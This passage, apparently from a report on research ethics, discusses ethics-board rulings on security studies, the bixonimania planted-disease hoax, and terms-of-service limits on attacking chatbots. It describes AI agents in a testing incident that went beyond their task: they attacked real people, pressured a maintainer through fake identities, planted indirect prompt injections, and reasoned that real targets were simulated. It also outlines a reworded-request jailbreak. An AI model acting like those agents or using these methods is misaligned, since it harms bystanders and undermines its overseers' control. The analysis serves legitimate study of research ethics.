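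A fuller form probably would not have changed the board's answer. Michael Oakes, an epidemiologist who had led review boards for 20 years and was about to become Minnesota's interim vice-president for research, defended the finding after the facts came out. Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021) reports that he thought it misguided to apply board procedures to computer science experiments and wanted the university's departments to oversee them instead. He agreed, however, that the researchers should have asked Linux for permission. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's chief maintainers, said he had been "researched on" and was unhappy to find out only afterwards.

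Kohno and colleagues take the opposite view from Oakes and write that both the researchers and the board "had missed the connection to human subjects research". The federal definition offers some support for each side. An investigator who emails a patch to a developer and reads the reply is plainly communicating with a person, but it is less clear whether the reply is information about that person or about how Linux reviews code. The conference's reviewers had praised the paper partly for explaining why maintainers might find such flaws difficult to detect. That explanation is at least partly a finding about people, which makes the board's answer harder to defend.

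The decision on Wu and Lu's Linux study is even harder to defend when compared with Clemson's. Clemson's board gave Cheng and colleagues full approval, treating their project as research with human subjects, although the testers were anonymous and may not have existed. Wu and Lu's board applied the same regulation and found no human subjects, although Linux developers review patches in public under their own names. The most likely explanation is how each team presented its project, since boards depend heavily on what researchers choose to tell them. Cheng and colleagues told their board before the study that the testers might need protection. Wu and Lu asked for review only after their experiment and described it in little detail.

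Readers of LWN, a Linux news site, argued about the case more bluntly. In a thread of reader comments, *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, gus3 (2021) accused the researchers of breaking the first rule of the Nuremberg Code, the 1947 principles on medical experiments, by not getting their subjects' consent. Another reader thought this was manufactured outrage, and wrote that by the same reasoning, a shop that varies its prices to see the effect on sales and an employer that sends its staff fake phishing emails would both be experimenting on humans. Someone else replied that a senior manager signs off on phishing tests and that employees have usually accepted terms that cover them; the kernel developers had accepted no such terms.

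The phishing comparison also fits AI. Red-teaming that a provider commissions is like the employer's test, and an outsider's attack is like the patches. The comparison also suggests that Wu and Lu could have asked one or two senior maintainers for permission without telling the others, which would have kept most of the surprise.

One of the four researchers who first complained to the conference also commented in the thread, arguing that wasting people's time without their consent is itself a harm and that a research group cannot decide by itself whether its experiments on people are ethical. A kernel developer who posts as tytso was more cynical, saying that the US National Science Foundation had paid for the work, so the university might have had to return the money if it conceded that this was human subjects research. That is speculation about motives, but federal funding does make the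 Common Rule apply to such research, and a board that reverses itself after the fact admits that its institution broke the rule.

The Linux developers had meanwhile banned the whole university from contributing. TechRadar's *Linux Foundation demands action from university found meddling with kernel* reported that the foundation's technical advisory board had set conditions for readmitting the university's contributors. One condition, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*, was that future ethics board reviews of experiments on people should normally ensure those people's consent. This would not have helped here, because Minnesota's review board had decided that the study wasn't an experiment on people. In the University of Minnesota's apology, *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings*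 (2021), the team regretted the extra work caused by an "inappropriately designed" project but did not revisit the review board's decision.

### Encore: two boards decline

Six years earlier, two other boards had given the same answer about a project with higher stakes. *Encore* (Burnett and Feamster, 2015) measured internet censorship through people's browsers without their knowledge. A website's owner added one line of code to a page. Each visitor's browser then silently tried to load something from a site that a government might be blocking, and reported to the researchers whether it had succeeded. Measurements came from 88,260 internet addresses in 170 countries, including China, Iran and Egypt. A government watching the traffic would have seen what looked like a visitor's computer requesting a banned site.

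*Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research, describes the Encore researchers conferring with their board before launch and the board declining to review the project. Burnett and Feamster, the researchers, give a more complicated timeline. In or before February 2014, they had informal discussions with the board at Georgia Tech, which concluded that Encore was not human subjects research and did not merit formal review. They began collecting data from real users in March, with a list of more than 300 web addresses. The board officially declined to review Encore only in September, after skeptical reviewers at one conference prompted the researchers to ask. Feamster then moved to Princeton. The chairs of SIGCOMM, a leading conference on computer networks, wanted a ruling, and in February 2015 the Princeton board also found that Encore did not involve human subjects. Both formal answers came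 well after the experiment had started, as in the Linux case.

The researchers made Encore safer over those months with little influence from the boards. Around the time collection began, they started discussing the project's ethics with a scholar at the Oxford Internet Institute. In May 2014, "out of ethical concern", they limited the measurements to a few sites. Their published results cover only Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, which ordinary web pages routinely contact through "like" buttons and embedded videos. A board that had accepted authority over the project could have required this limit before measurements began.

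The boards reasoned that Encore did not collect or analyze information that identified anyone, which was open to dispute even then. Narayanan and Zevenbergen point out in *No Encore for Encore?* that the federal office in charge of the human subjects rules had issued no formal statement on whether an internet address identifies a person, while another office in the same department treats it as a direct identifier under health privacy law. They also find a gap in the rules' definition, which covers data that the investigator collects. Its drafters probably didn't foresee a study that causes somebody else, here the censor, to collect data about a person. The definition misses planted content for a similar reason, since any harm reaches the user through the provider's system.

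Narayanan and Zevenbergen discuss a test proposed by Simson Garfinkel, who thinks that much of computer security research should count as human subjects research. He asks whether an experiment would still be useful if a random process, not a human, had generated the data. They write that Encore would do very well with robots visiting web pages at random, and in some ways better than with people. The test works sensibly for the other cases. A jailbreak study would lose nothing, since its data come from a model. The Linux study would have been pointless with random acceptances and rejections, because the researchers wanted to know what competent reviewers would let through. The test therefore separates the jailbreak and Linux studies, which the boards put in the same category. But it wouldn't count Encore as human subjects research, even though Encore was the one project that could have brought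 someone to the attention of the police, because it considers only whether people are the source of the data, not whether they are in danger.

SIGCOMM published the paper with a disclaimer on its first page, which Narayanan and Zevenbergen call unprecedented. The committee stated that it would have rejected the paper without review if the authors had not engaged with their boards, or if the boards had found the research unethical. Since the boards "did not flag the research as unethical", the committee went ahead, without endorsing the technique or the experiments. But the boards had decided that the project was outside their remit, so they had not judged whether it was ethical. SIGCOMM treated that decision as meeting its condition, and the chairs of IEEE S&P did the same with the Linux paper five years later.

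The SIGCOMM committee objected that users in countries without due process might face repercussions, and that most people affected by censorship would probably refuse to take part if asked. Burnett and Feamster replied that asking was impractical because they would have to explain cross-origin requests, the browser feature they relied on, in dozens of languages. They also argued that consent might even increase the danger, since a user who has agreed to the test can no longer plausibly claim ignorance. Narayanan and Zevenbergen answer that deniability may not protect anyone where courts are not independent.

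Burnett and Feamster also argued that trackers and malware already make browsers do things their owners never asked for. Princeton's research integrity office had itself said that users have little control over this traffic. The argument has some force because the federal definition of minimal risk uses the risks of daily life as its baseline. The same reasoning would suggest that planting one more falsehood in a chatbot hardly matters, because chatbots already make things up. Narayanan and Zevenbergen reply that advertisers' practices already violate users' expectations, and that researchers who measure themselves against advertisers join an "ethical race to the bottom".

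### Princeton's emails and Zurich's Reddit accounts

Sri Ramulu and colleagues list deceptive legal requests to companies among the methods that have recently drawn attention for their doubtful ethics. In the best-known example, again from Princeton, researchers there and at Radboud University in the Netherlands emailed website operators under invented names in 2021 to ask how they handled requests under European and Californian privacy law. Some operators of small personal sites took the email for the start of a lawsuit and worried about or paid for legal advice. The team stopped the study that December and apologized. According to the team, Princeton's board had reviewed the method in advance and found it was not human subjects research.

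Asking the review board first made no difference in this case. The emails asked about a website's procedures, so the answers counted as information about an organization, and the person who had to write them did not legally count as a research subject. A provider's employee who reads a researcher's jailbreak prompts is in the same position, except that the Princeton team knew its emails would reach people.

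The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit, a discussion site, used AI to study people rather than attacking an AI system. From late 2024 into 2025, researchers ran AI-written accounts in a forum where users invite others to change their minds, and measured how persuasive the accounts were. Some accounts posed as people with invented histories, including a survivor of sexual assault. The participants learned of the study only when it was over. They were clearly research subjects, even without a theory of secondary stakeholders, and a faculty ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand. It called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's rules. The advice was not binding, and the study went ahead even though the forum banned undisclosed AI content. So recognizing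 people as research subjects doesn't protect them unless the committee can also stop the study, as an American board can.

### How many security papers mention a board

These cases are well known because they went wrong or, in Clemson's case, because the authors explained themselves at length. Ordinary papers include much less detail. Of the 1,154 security papers from 2024 that Sri Ramulu and colleagues read, 839 did not discuss ethics. Most of those presented theory, proofs, system designs or methods for finding flaws, and did not report specific vulnerabilities or study people. Another 45 mentioned ethics outside a dedicated section, and 270 had a section on it.

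Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 99 mentioned a board's approval, as did 52 of the other papers, for a total of 151. Nine papers reported that their authors had wanted a review but had no board available. More papers, 257, mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. Telling the vendor is a more common sign of ethical care in this field than asking a board, which makes sense because most of the work is about flaws in products. However, disclosure doesn't help people whom the experiment has already affected.

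The count covers only one year at four conferences, and its readers may have missed papers that described their precautions in unusual words. Sri Ramulu and colleagues also note that their data exclude research that was never published, or never conducted, for ethical reasons. This makes it hard to judge how strict boards are. None of the American boards described above turned a study down, but rejected studies rarely become papers. Informal advice is even less likely to become public. Outsiders know about Georgia Tech's early conversations with the Encore team only because the team included them in a published timeline. So nobody can say what share of proposed attacks boards approve, allow as outside their remit, or quietly discourage.

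Some recent studies that attacked live AI services report a review board's decision, including *Beyond the Prompt* and the study that put look-alike add-ons into public repositories. Neither decision dealt with the hardest situation, in which the researcher knowingly exposes the public to something harmful. A published decision on a live planted-content experiment like the bixonimania hoax would be much more informative.

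### Papers that declare no approval necessary

Many papers about attacking language models appear at machine learning conferences, which are not included in the count of security papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has authors fill in a checklist that is printed with the paper. In one item, authors report whether the paper describes the risks to study participants, whether the researchers disclosed those risks, and whether they obtained a review board's approval or an equivalent. Authors may answer "N/A", which the conference defines to mean that the paper involves neither crowdsourcing nor research with human subjects.

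Jailbreak papers tend to use that option and add a sentence. *JailBound* (2026), a study of where models stop refusing, has the fullest sentence, stating that it "does not involve human-subject research, so IRB approval is not applicable". *PlanFlip* (2026), on prompt injection against groups of cooperating AI agents, states "No human subjects are involved in this research". *Attack via Overfitting* (2025), which breaks models' refusals by training them further on ten harmless examples, states only "Our research does not require an IRB approval" and gives no reason. The answers in *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) are nearly the same as these.

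An ordinary jailbreak study very likely involves no human subjects. Under the American definition, a researcher could truthfully say the same of a study that planted false medical advice online and recorded only how chatbots responded to it.

After the Linux case, the IEEE S&P committee held that a board should decide, before the experiment, whether research involves human subjects. Under the NeurIPS guidelines, authors judge this for themselves, though human subjects research may require approval, depending on the country, and authors who obtained approval should say so clearly. None of the five answers indicates that the authors had asked a board. They most likely concluded on their own that their work had no human subjects, but a team whose board had formally found this could have written the same sentence.

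Reviewers cannot easily find out either. To keep submissions anonymous, NeurIPS asks authors to leave out the name of the institution that conducted any review. A reviewer who doubts an answer therefore does not know which board to contact while the paper is under consideration. In the Linux case, the program committee learned how little the board had known only by reading the board's own documents.

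## Harm to users, bystanders and providers

A study with no human subjects can still hurt people. Computer security researchers use the word "stakeholder" for anyone who can affect a project or be affected by it. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen et al., 2025) divides stakeholders into direct and indirect ones. Direct stakeholders interact with the research or have an explicit part in it. They include participants, the people who run or maintain the system, people whose personal details appear in the data, and the researchers. Indirect stakeholders are further removed from the research but still affected by it. They include end users, the wider public, private companies, and criminals, who count as stakeholders because they can misuse the published results.

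With chatbots, the distance can be short, because nobody checks an answer before the user reads it. Davis and colleagues accept that security research blurs the line between direct and indirect. For attacks on AI, it is more useful to separate the system's users, its provider, and bystanders, who may never have used the system.

### How harm reaches people

Planted content can reach other users, unlike a jailbreak in a private account, because the system can give the same false material to anyone who asks a related question. Researchers can also misjudge how far it will spread. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that she made little effort to promote her invented eye condition and was surprised when chatbots picked up even the blog posts. In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published work with Anthropic and the Alan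 Turing Institute on poisoned training data. According to AISI's summary, the work suggests that such attacks may be easier than people had believed. If so, a small experiment may affect more people than its designer intended.

Exposed data can do harm as soon as a stranger reads it. An extraction study exposes it further, to the research team, anyone with access to the team's files, and the public if the paper prints a real passage as proof. Davis and colleagues point out that a study of a dataset can expose users without involving them directly, if somebody works out who they are. Researchers can remove much of this risk by storing counts instead of passages and masking names in printed examples.

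Planted material is harder to contain because software copies it automatically. The nonprofit Common Crawl has archived the web since 2007, and developers train language models on its archive. A falsehood can remain in the archive after the researcher deletes the page.

An attack can also make a service worse for its other customers. Bulk queries take up computing capacity, though a few thousand prompts from a university would probably go unnoticed. The provider's reaction matters more, because a company may tighten its filters against a jailbreak until they also refuse legitimate requests, or it may have to withdraw the model.

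Finally, criminals can copy a published attack. Coordinated disclosure is supposed to give the provider time to fix the flaw first, but some flaws in language models have no complete fix. The software developer Simon Willison describes one on his weblog, found by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Models rely partly on style to distinguish their own reasoning from a user's text, so a model may mistake a sentence added by an attacker for its own reasoning if the style matches. When the researchers reworded the added text in a different style, the attack's average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. They expect defenses to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models learn to tell the sources apart. Waiting 90 days before publication may let a provider block one version of such an attack but not the others. On the other hand, an attack this simple is easy to rediscover,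 so keeping it secret may not protect people for long either.

### Bixonimania

Osmanovic Thunström's invented disease put false answers in front of users and long outlasted the point at which chatbots first repeated it. The main events took just over two years:

- March 16, 2024: a post on Medium, a blogging site, introduces bixonimania.
- April 2024: three major chatbots describe the disease as real.
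- April 26 and May 6, 2024: two preprints appear under invented authors' names.
- November 27, 2024: the journal *Cureus* publishes an article that cites the disease as real.
- March 30, 2026: *Cureus* retracts the article.
- April 7, 2026: *Nature* reports the experiment. The preprint server removes both papers the same year.

The team designed the material to seem credible to software and to people who wouldn't look closely. Osmanovic Thunström invented a university because universities rank highly as sources, and a researcher because she thought individuals carried more weight than companies. She also put the name on several sites so it wouldn't depend on one page.

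A careful reader could have found many signs that the preprints were fake. Besides the lead author's name and the statement that the paper was made up, the preprints described 50 "made-up individuals" as patients and placed the university in a city that doesn't exist. Their acknowledgments named colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise and Professor Ross Geller, a character from the sitcom *Friends*, and the Galactic Triad and the Sideshow Bob Foundation were listed as funders.

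Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* collects some of the chatbots' answers from April 2024, as *Nature* reported them. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might be signs of it. Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease, which few people outside the team had reason to ask, but others came from questions about discolored eyelids and blue light, which an ordinary user could easily ask.

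In Osmanovic Thunström's own tests, a chatbot suggested bixonimania only after it had raised conjunctivitis and allergies, asked about screen time, and offered other causes of darkened skin. This probably limited how many people saw it. But those who did see it were people whom the common explanations hadn't satisfied, and some of them may have needed a doctor. It may be impossible to count the affected users, but they would come from a very large group. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on Nurse.org, puts the number of people who use ChatGPT for health information at more than 40 million.

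The article in *Cureus* involved another group of bystanders. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 people with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in rural northern India. Patients with severe darkening averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild darkening. When discussing screens, the three dermatologists called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and said research on its mechanism was underway. The invented disease fitted their result, which may be why they didn't check the reference more carefully.

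Their patients had given informed consent, and the institute's ethics committee had approved the study. The committee's role was to protect patients during the research, and it would not normally check the references in the finished article. When *Cureus* retracted the article 16 months later, the authors lost a publication, and the patients had given their time to a study that nobody should now cite. The authors bear much of the blame, because anyone who had read the preprint would have seen that it was a joke. Still, neither they nor their patients had agreed to take part in Osmanovic Thunström's experiment.

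Choosing a mild disease reduced the risk of harm but did not remove it. Advice to spend less time at a screen is unlikely to injure anyone, and an invented cancer would have been indefensible. But a false diagnosis of a mild condition can still do damage by taking the place of a real one. Of the 250 patients whom Banchhor and colleagues examined, 26 were anemic and 22 had thyroid disorders, both of which a doctor can look for with blood tests. A person who accepts bixonimania as the explanation may never be tested. People with dark circles also treat themselves. Half of the patients had tried home remedies, and 94 had used creams and similar products without medical advice, some of them containing strong steroids. The study's retraction is a reason for caution about the exact figures, but they make it hard to assume that people ignore what they read about dark circles.

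The clues were less useful as protection, because most of them were in the preprints and a chatbot's user sees only the answer. Any answer from before April 26 must have drawn on the blog posts alone, since the first preprint did not yet exist. The name "bixonimania" was one clue that did reach users. Doctors use the ending "-mania" for psychiatric conditions, so a clinician might have found it suspicious in the name of an eye disease, but a patient probably wouldn't have. By contrast, the spoken warnings in the Clemson team's voice apps reached whoever opened the app. The preprints' scholarly format may even have made the jokes less effective. A researcher named Omar, whom the Nurse.org article quotes from *Nature*, said that models make more errors when a text looks professional and reads as if a doctor had written it.

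Convenience was also part of the reason Osmanovic Thunström chose a disease. She wanted to show her students, most of whom were in medicine or other health fields, how a loose mention on the web becomes an established fact in a language model. An invented species of moth would have shown the same process without misleading a patient, but it would not have shown whether AI companies screen medical claims more carefully, which is arguably more important to know.

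The hardest part of the experiment to defend is how long the material stayed up. By the end of April 2024, the team had evidence that chatbots would repeat the falsehood, and leaving the material up exposed more users each month. Taking the preprints down that summer might have prevented the *Cureus* citation, but the team would then have missed its second finding, that an invented disease could get through peer review. A board could reasonably have allowed the first phase and asked for a new justification before the second. Several chatbots began giving corrected answers after *Nature*'s report, so a prominent correction in 2024 might have had the same effect.

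### A security test that reached strangers

Osmanovic Thunström meant her falsehood to reach the public web, but a test by AISI in July 2026 reached outsiders unintentionally. AISI had the providers' permission and used versions of the models that customers cannot buy, so the test was not an attack on a public service. It is still the clearest recent case of an AI test that acted directly on strangers.

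AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of how well AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI ran 122 attempts with seven models, switched off the providers' filters against cyber misuse, and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the attempts, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

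In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project on GitHub, then created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. It also sent messages to strangers, some with harmful files, and planted hidden instructions where other people's AI coding assistants might follow them (indirect prompt injection). The maintainer refused the code, much as Linux developers had refused the buggy patches from Minnesota. The activity began on July 25, and AISI's security staff noticed it on July 28 because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped the tests within an hour.

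AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the 43 attempts with Mythos 5 "impacted real people and organizations". Both can be true if "harm" means only a compromised computer, but the maintainer still spent time on a fraudulent submission and had to deal with people who didn't exist. AISI concedes that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. For example, one member of the public opened the suspicious code only inside an isolated environment.

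The incident report does not mention an ethics board. According to the report, AISI had judged the risk of leaving internet access open acceptable for earlier generations of models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Some task prompts also contained mistakes that made the intended solution look impossible, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

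The reviews AISI describes came after the incident. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), published that October, examines why the model failed to respect the limits of its task. AISI also planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October 1, it had resumed most of its work after adding live monitoring, tightening internet controls and changing how it makes decisions about risk, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.

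These are technical reviews, and they seem better suited to the problem than a single ethics approval would have been. A board applying the American definition of human subjects would probably have found none. Even a board that considered bystanders might have approved the test once, for a weaker model, and not reviewed it again. AISI's mistake was to apply an old decision to a new system. A rule requiring a new decision for each more capable model would have addressed that.

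Other testers have found similar incidents long after they happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into outsiders' systems during security tests. An evaluation partner had built the tests, and a configuration error had connected supposedly isolated models to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test records. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, among records the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Because the models' actions were on record, Anthropic was able to tell everyone affected.

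### A jailbreak and the loss of two models

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. In a statement that Willison reproduces in part, the company wrote that the government had cited national security in its letter but given no specifics. Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak of Fable 5.

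The best account of the jailbreak comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. Anthropic, which she said was not paying her, had shown her the White House's report and asked for her opinion. The researchers, whom *The Atlantic* describes only as IT experts, collected open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

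Anthropic described the result as a potential narrow jailbreak, rather than a universal one that would unlock many kinds of forbidden request. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor flaws that were already public and that other companies' models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but Moussouris agreed with the company and called the behavior "the model working as intended". She also argued that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

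Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and Willison's access to Fable 5 ended at 9:59 that evening. Three days later, Anthropic staff were due to meet officials at the Commerce Department. The staff included Nicholas Carlini, who had worked on extracting ChatGPT's training data. The news site Axios attributed the dispute partly to personality clashes, citing unnamed sources close to both sides. One source suggested that a change of attitude at Anthropic might settle it. By October, Anthropic was again listing Fable 5 among its generally released models.

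The jailbreak may therefore have been only part of the reason for the order. Still, the case shows that an experiment's eventual effects can be hard to predict from its setting. The researchers worked with test code and, by Moussouris's account, touched nobody's data. The study was very mild by the usual standards, yet every customer of two models lost access, including people who used Fable 5 to repair software.

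Holding the researchers responsible for the government's decision would be unfair, but they do have some control over how others read a finding. They can help officials judge the danger by comparing the jailbreak with what other public models do when simply asked, and by stating whether the method works on one kind of request or many.

### What providers can lose

The June order is an extreme example of how an attack can harm a provider, and most of the harms are smaller. Queries use computing power, for example, and the provider bears the whole expense when someone opens dozens of free accounts to run them. Researchers who pay for their queries, as Nasr and colleagues did, cover at least part of it.

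Staff time is probably the larger burden. Employees have to reproduce a reported flaw, decide how serious it is and look for a fix, and they do much of this even when the report turns out to be wrong. Companies that had nothing to do with the research can also lose staff time. After AISI's incident, GitHub's staff helped remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted.

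An attack may reveal trade secrets. Many chatbots follow a system prompt, which is instructions that the provider writes and the user normally doesn't see. The loss from exposing one is often modest. Willison has written about the system prompts of Anthropic's Claude 4 models, some of which the company published and some of which leaked. Revealing how a provider's filters work is more serious, because it helps criminals as well as competitors. Researchers can usually show that an attack works without publishing the secret it reveals.

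Damage to a company's reputation needs different treatment from other harms, because the purpose of a study is often to inform the public. A provider is entitled to accuracy and a fair comparison, but not to protection from accurate bad news about its product. If a team tests only one company's chatbot and publishes its failures, readers may conclude that rival chatbots are safer, even though nobody has checked.

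### Whether a company can be wronged

Davis and colleagues count private institutions as stakeholders because a study may affect their systems, data or reputations. That doesn't give a company the same moral claim as a person. Respect for persons, the principle behind informed consent, protects people's ability to decide what happens in their own lives, and a company has no life of its own to direct. When a company loses money, the loss falls on its owners, employees and customers.

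People can still wrong a company in more limited ways, such as lying about it, taking its property or breaking an agreement with it. An attack that violates the terms of service may be a breach of contract. A sufficiently important public interest can outweigh these wrongs more easily than it can outweigh using a person as an unwilling subject. Few people think a restaurant critic needs the owner's permission to review a meal, but they would object if the critic broke into the kitchen to copy the recipes.

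The distinction is weaker for small organizations. A developer who runs a chatbot alone has to deal with an attack on it alone, and may have no lawyer or security staff. The open-source maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive also had no large company to handle the consequences. How many people share the burden and how easily they can bear it seem to matter more than whether the target is legally a company.

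### Asking permission first

Asking the provider for permission spoils some tests but hardly affects others. Telling a chatbot's maker about a study doesn't make the chatbot harder to jailbreak, unless the maker changes the model or treats the researcher's account differently. But advance notice would have spoiled Clemson's test of vetting. A provider that knew the name bixonimania could also have blocked that one word, and the experiment would then not have tested how the provider handles false medical claims in general. As a compromise, the provider could agree to a test within the next year without learning the date or the subject.

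The stronger objection to requiring permission is that companies can refuse it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that even AISI, a government institute, has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill, and that its access to models before release has been under threat. A doctoral student has much less to offer a provider. If every attack needed consent, companies could approve friendly researchers and refuse those most likely to embarrass them.

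Cooperating with providers has advantages for research. Providers trusted AISI as a testing partner, so it could switch off their misuse filters, which an outsider with an ordinary account can't do. Providers can also warn researchers about risks that aren't visible from outside.

But a provider can consent only for itself. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to AISI's tests, but they could not consent for the maintainer or for GitHub, which confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. Even if Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had all approved the bixonimania experiment, the patients who received the diagnosis would not have consented to it.

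### The harm of flaws that nobody finds

Researchers who avoid this work also leave people at risk, because the flaws remain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models before release. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If well-meaning researchers don't find such methods, criminals may find them first and would have no reason to tell the provider. Osmanovic Thunström similarly warns that others could use her method to plant content maliciously.

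Chatbots also put users at risk before anyone experimented on them. The Nurse.org article cites a 2026 report on health technology hazards from ECRI, a patient safety organization. The report found that chatbots had suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and invented body parts. One fake eye disease added little to this risk, and it drew far more attention to the problem than another warning would have.

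This argument justifies an attack only if somebody can act on the result and no safer method would have produced it. It is doubtful that the bixonimania experiment meets the first condition. Chatbots can now correct that falsehood, but this doesn't show that they would correct others.

The second condition looks different after AISI's incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked there too, even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. In its written reasoning, it frequently treated the targets as part of the simulation, on invalid grounds. Other providers' models behaved similarly.

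The researchers recommend treating bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions the simulation, because the agent in the original incident had reasoned the same way while targeting real people. If they are right, evaluators can learn a lot about this flaw without putting outsiders at risk. In September 2026, using only simulations, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

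However, AISI ran these simulations because something had already gone wrong on the open internet. AISI says this kind of deception had been largely theoretical until recently. Live tests are probably most valuable when nobody yet knows that a type of flaw exists, and they become less valuable once researchers can reproduce it safely. Inventing a second disease would therefore need a better justification than inventing the first. For example, a provider might claim to have fixed the problem when no private test could check that claim.

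## Terms of service and the law on unauthorized testing

An attack on a chatbot can break a contract without being a crime, and a legal attack can still be unethical. Contract and hacking law were both at issue when the company hiQ Labs copied public profiles from LinkedIn. In April 2022, a federal appeals court held that the copying probably didn't violate the US anti-hacking law, but that November a lower court in the same case held that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Neither court had to decide whether hiQ had behaved ethically. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) likewise treats contract, hacking and copyright law as separate sources of risk.

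### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", listing both alongside weapons development and real-money gambling. OpenAI may grant exceptions to particular partners, case by case. The policies also allow research and "model evaluation and benchmarking", but do not define the boundary between evaluation and unsolicited safety testing. For example, a team that asks a chatbot a thousand harmful questions and counts the refusals is arguably doing both.

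OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individual users outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. They prohibit users from automatically extracting data or output, bypassing safety measures, or getting around rate limits, which cap how many queries an account can send in a given time. Developers who connect their own software to the models through an interface called an API come under OpenAI's *Business terms*, which let them extract data only in the ways the API permits. Sending thousands of automated queries is therefore normal for a paying developer, but someone who does it by running a script in the ordinary chat window breaches the terms.

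Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid scraping, automated access without an API key, and bypassing protective measures. They also forbid conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Read literally, this clause could cover an accurate study that embarrasses the company. A court might read it more narrowly, but a researcher can't count on that. Users also agree to cover Anthropic's losses and legal fees if they breach the terms, while Anthropic limits its own liability to the greater of $100 or six months of the user's fees. OpenAI asks only businesses and organizations to cover its losses.

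A separate Anthropic policy permits security research if the researcher owns the system, has the owner's authorization, or is working within a bug bounty program. This allows people to use Claude to test their own networks, but anyone attacking Claude itself would need Anthropic's authorization or a bounty program that covers the attack. Google's general terms of May 2024 similarly treated jailbreaking and prompt injection as abuse unless they were part of Google's own safety and bug-testing programs.

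Some types of attack study breach more of these clauses than others. A jailbreak breaches nearly all of them, and bulk extraction of memorized text breaches several. The Clemson team deliberately built voice apps that broke Amazon's and Google's rules for developers. But Osmanovic Thunström didn't need any AI company's agreement to describe a fake eye disease on a blog, and asking a chatbot about sore eyes is ordinary use. That experiment may have breached the fewest terms even though it put the most strangers at risk, because providers write terms mainly to protect their own services.

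### Lost accounts

A provider can punish a breach of its terms by closing the account, without going to court. OpenAI reserves the right to do so if a user breaks its rules or could cause "risk or harm" to the company or anyone else, though the user can appeal. Lawsuits are less likely. Most disputes under OpenAI's consumer terms go to private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days. The company can still ask a court to stop unauthorized use.

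The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) discusses two research projects that ran into account suspensions. Gelei Deng and colleagues, who tested jailbreaks on several chatbots, left Baidu's Ernie out of their main experiment and ran only a small test on it, partly because repeated failed attempts led to account suspension. Reid Southen studied how often the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted pictures. After he reported his first results publicly, Midjourney banned him twice and added a warning to its terms that users who try to violate intellectual property rights could face legal action or a permanent ban. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project, but Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees.

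Both teams still published. The U.S. Copyright Office also lists several studies that attacked ChatGPT, Claude or Google's Bard without reporting any trouble. Enforcement seems to have been patchy, at least until 2024, but published papers may understate it because a project that ends with a closed account is less likely to become a paper. Researchers who rely on the same account for other work risk disrupting that work as well as losing the subscription fee.

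### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

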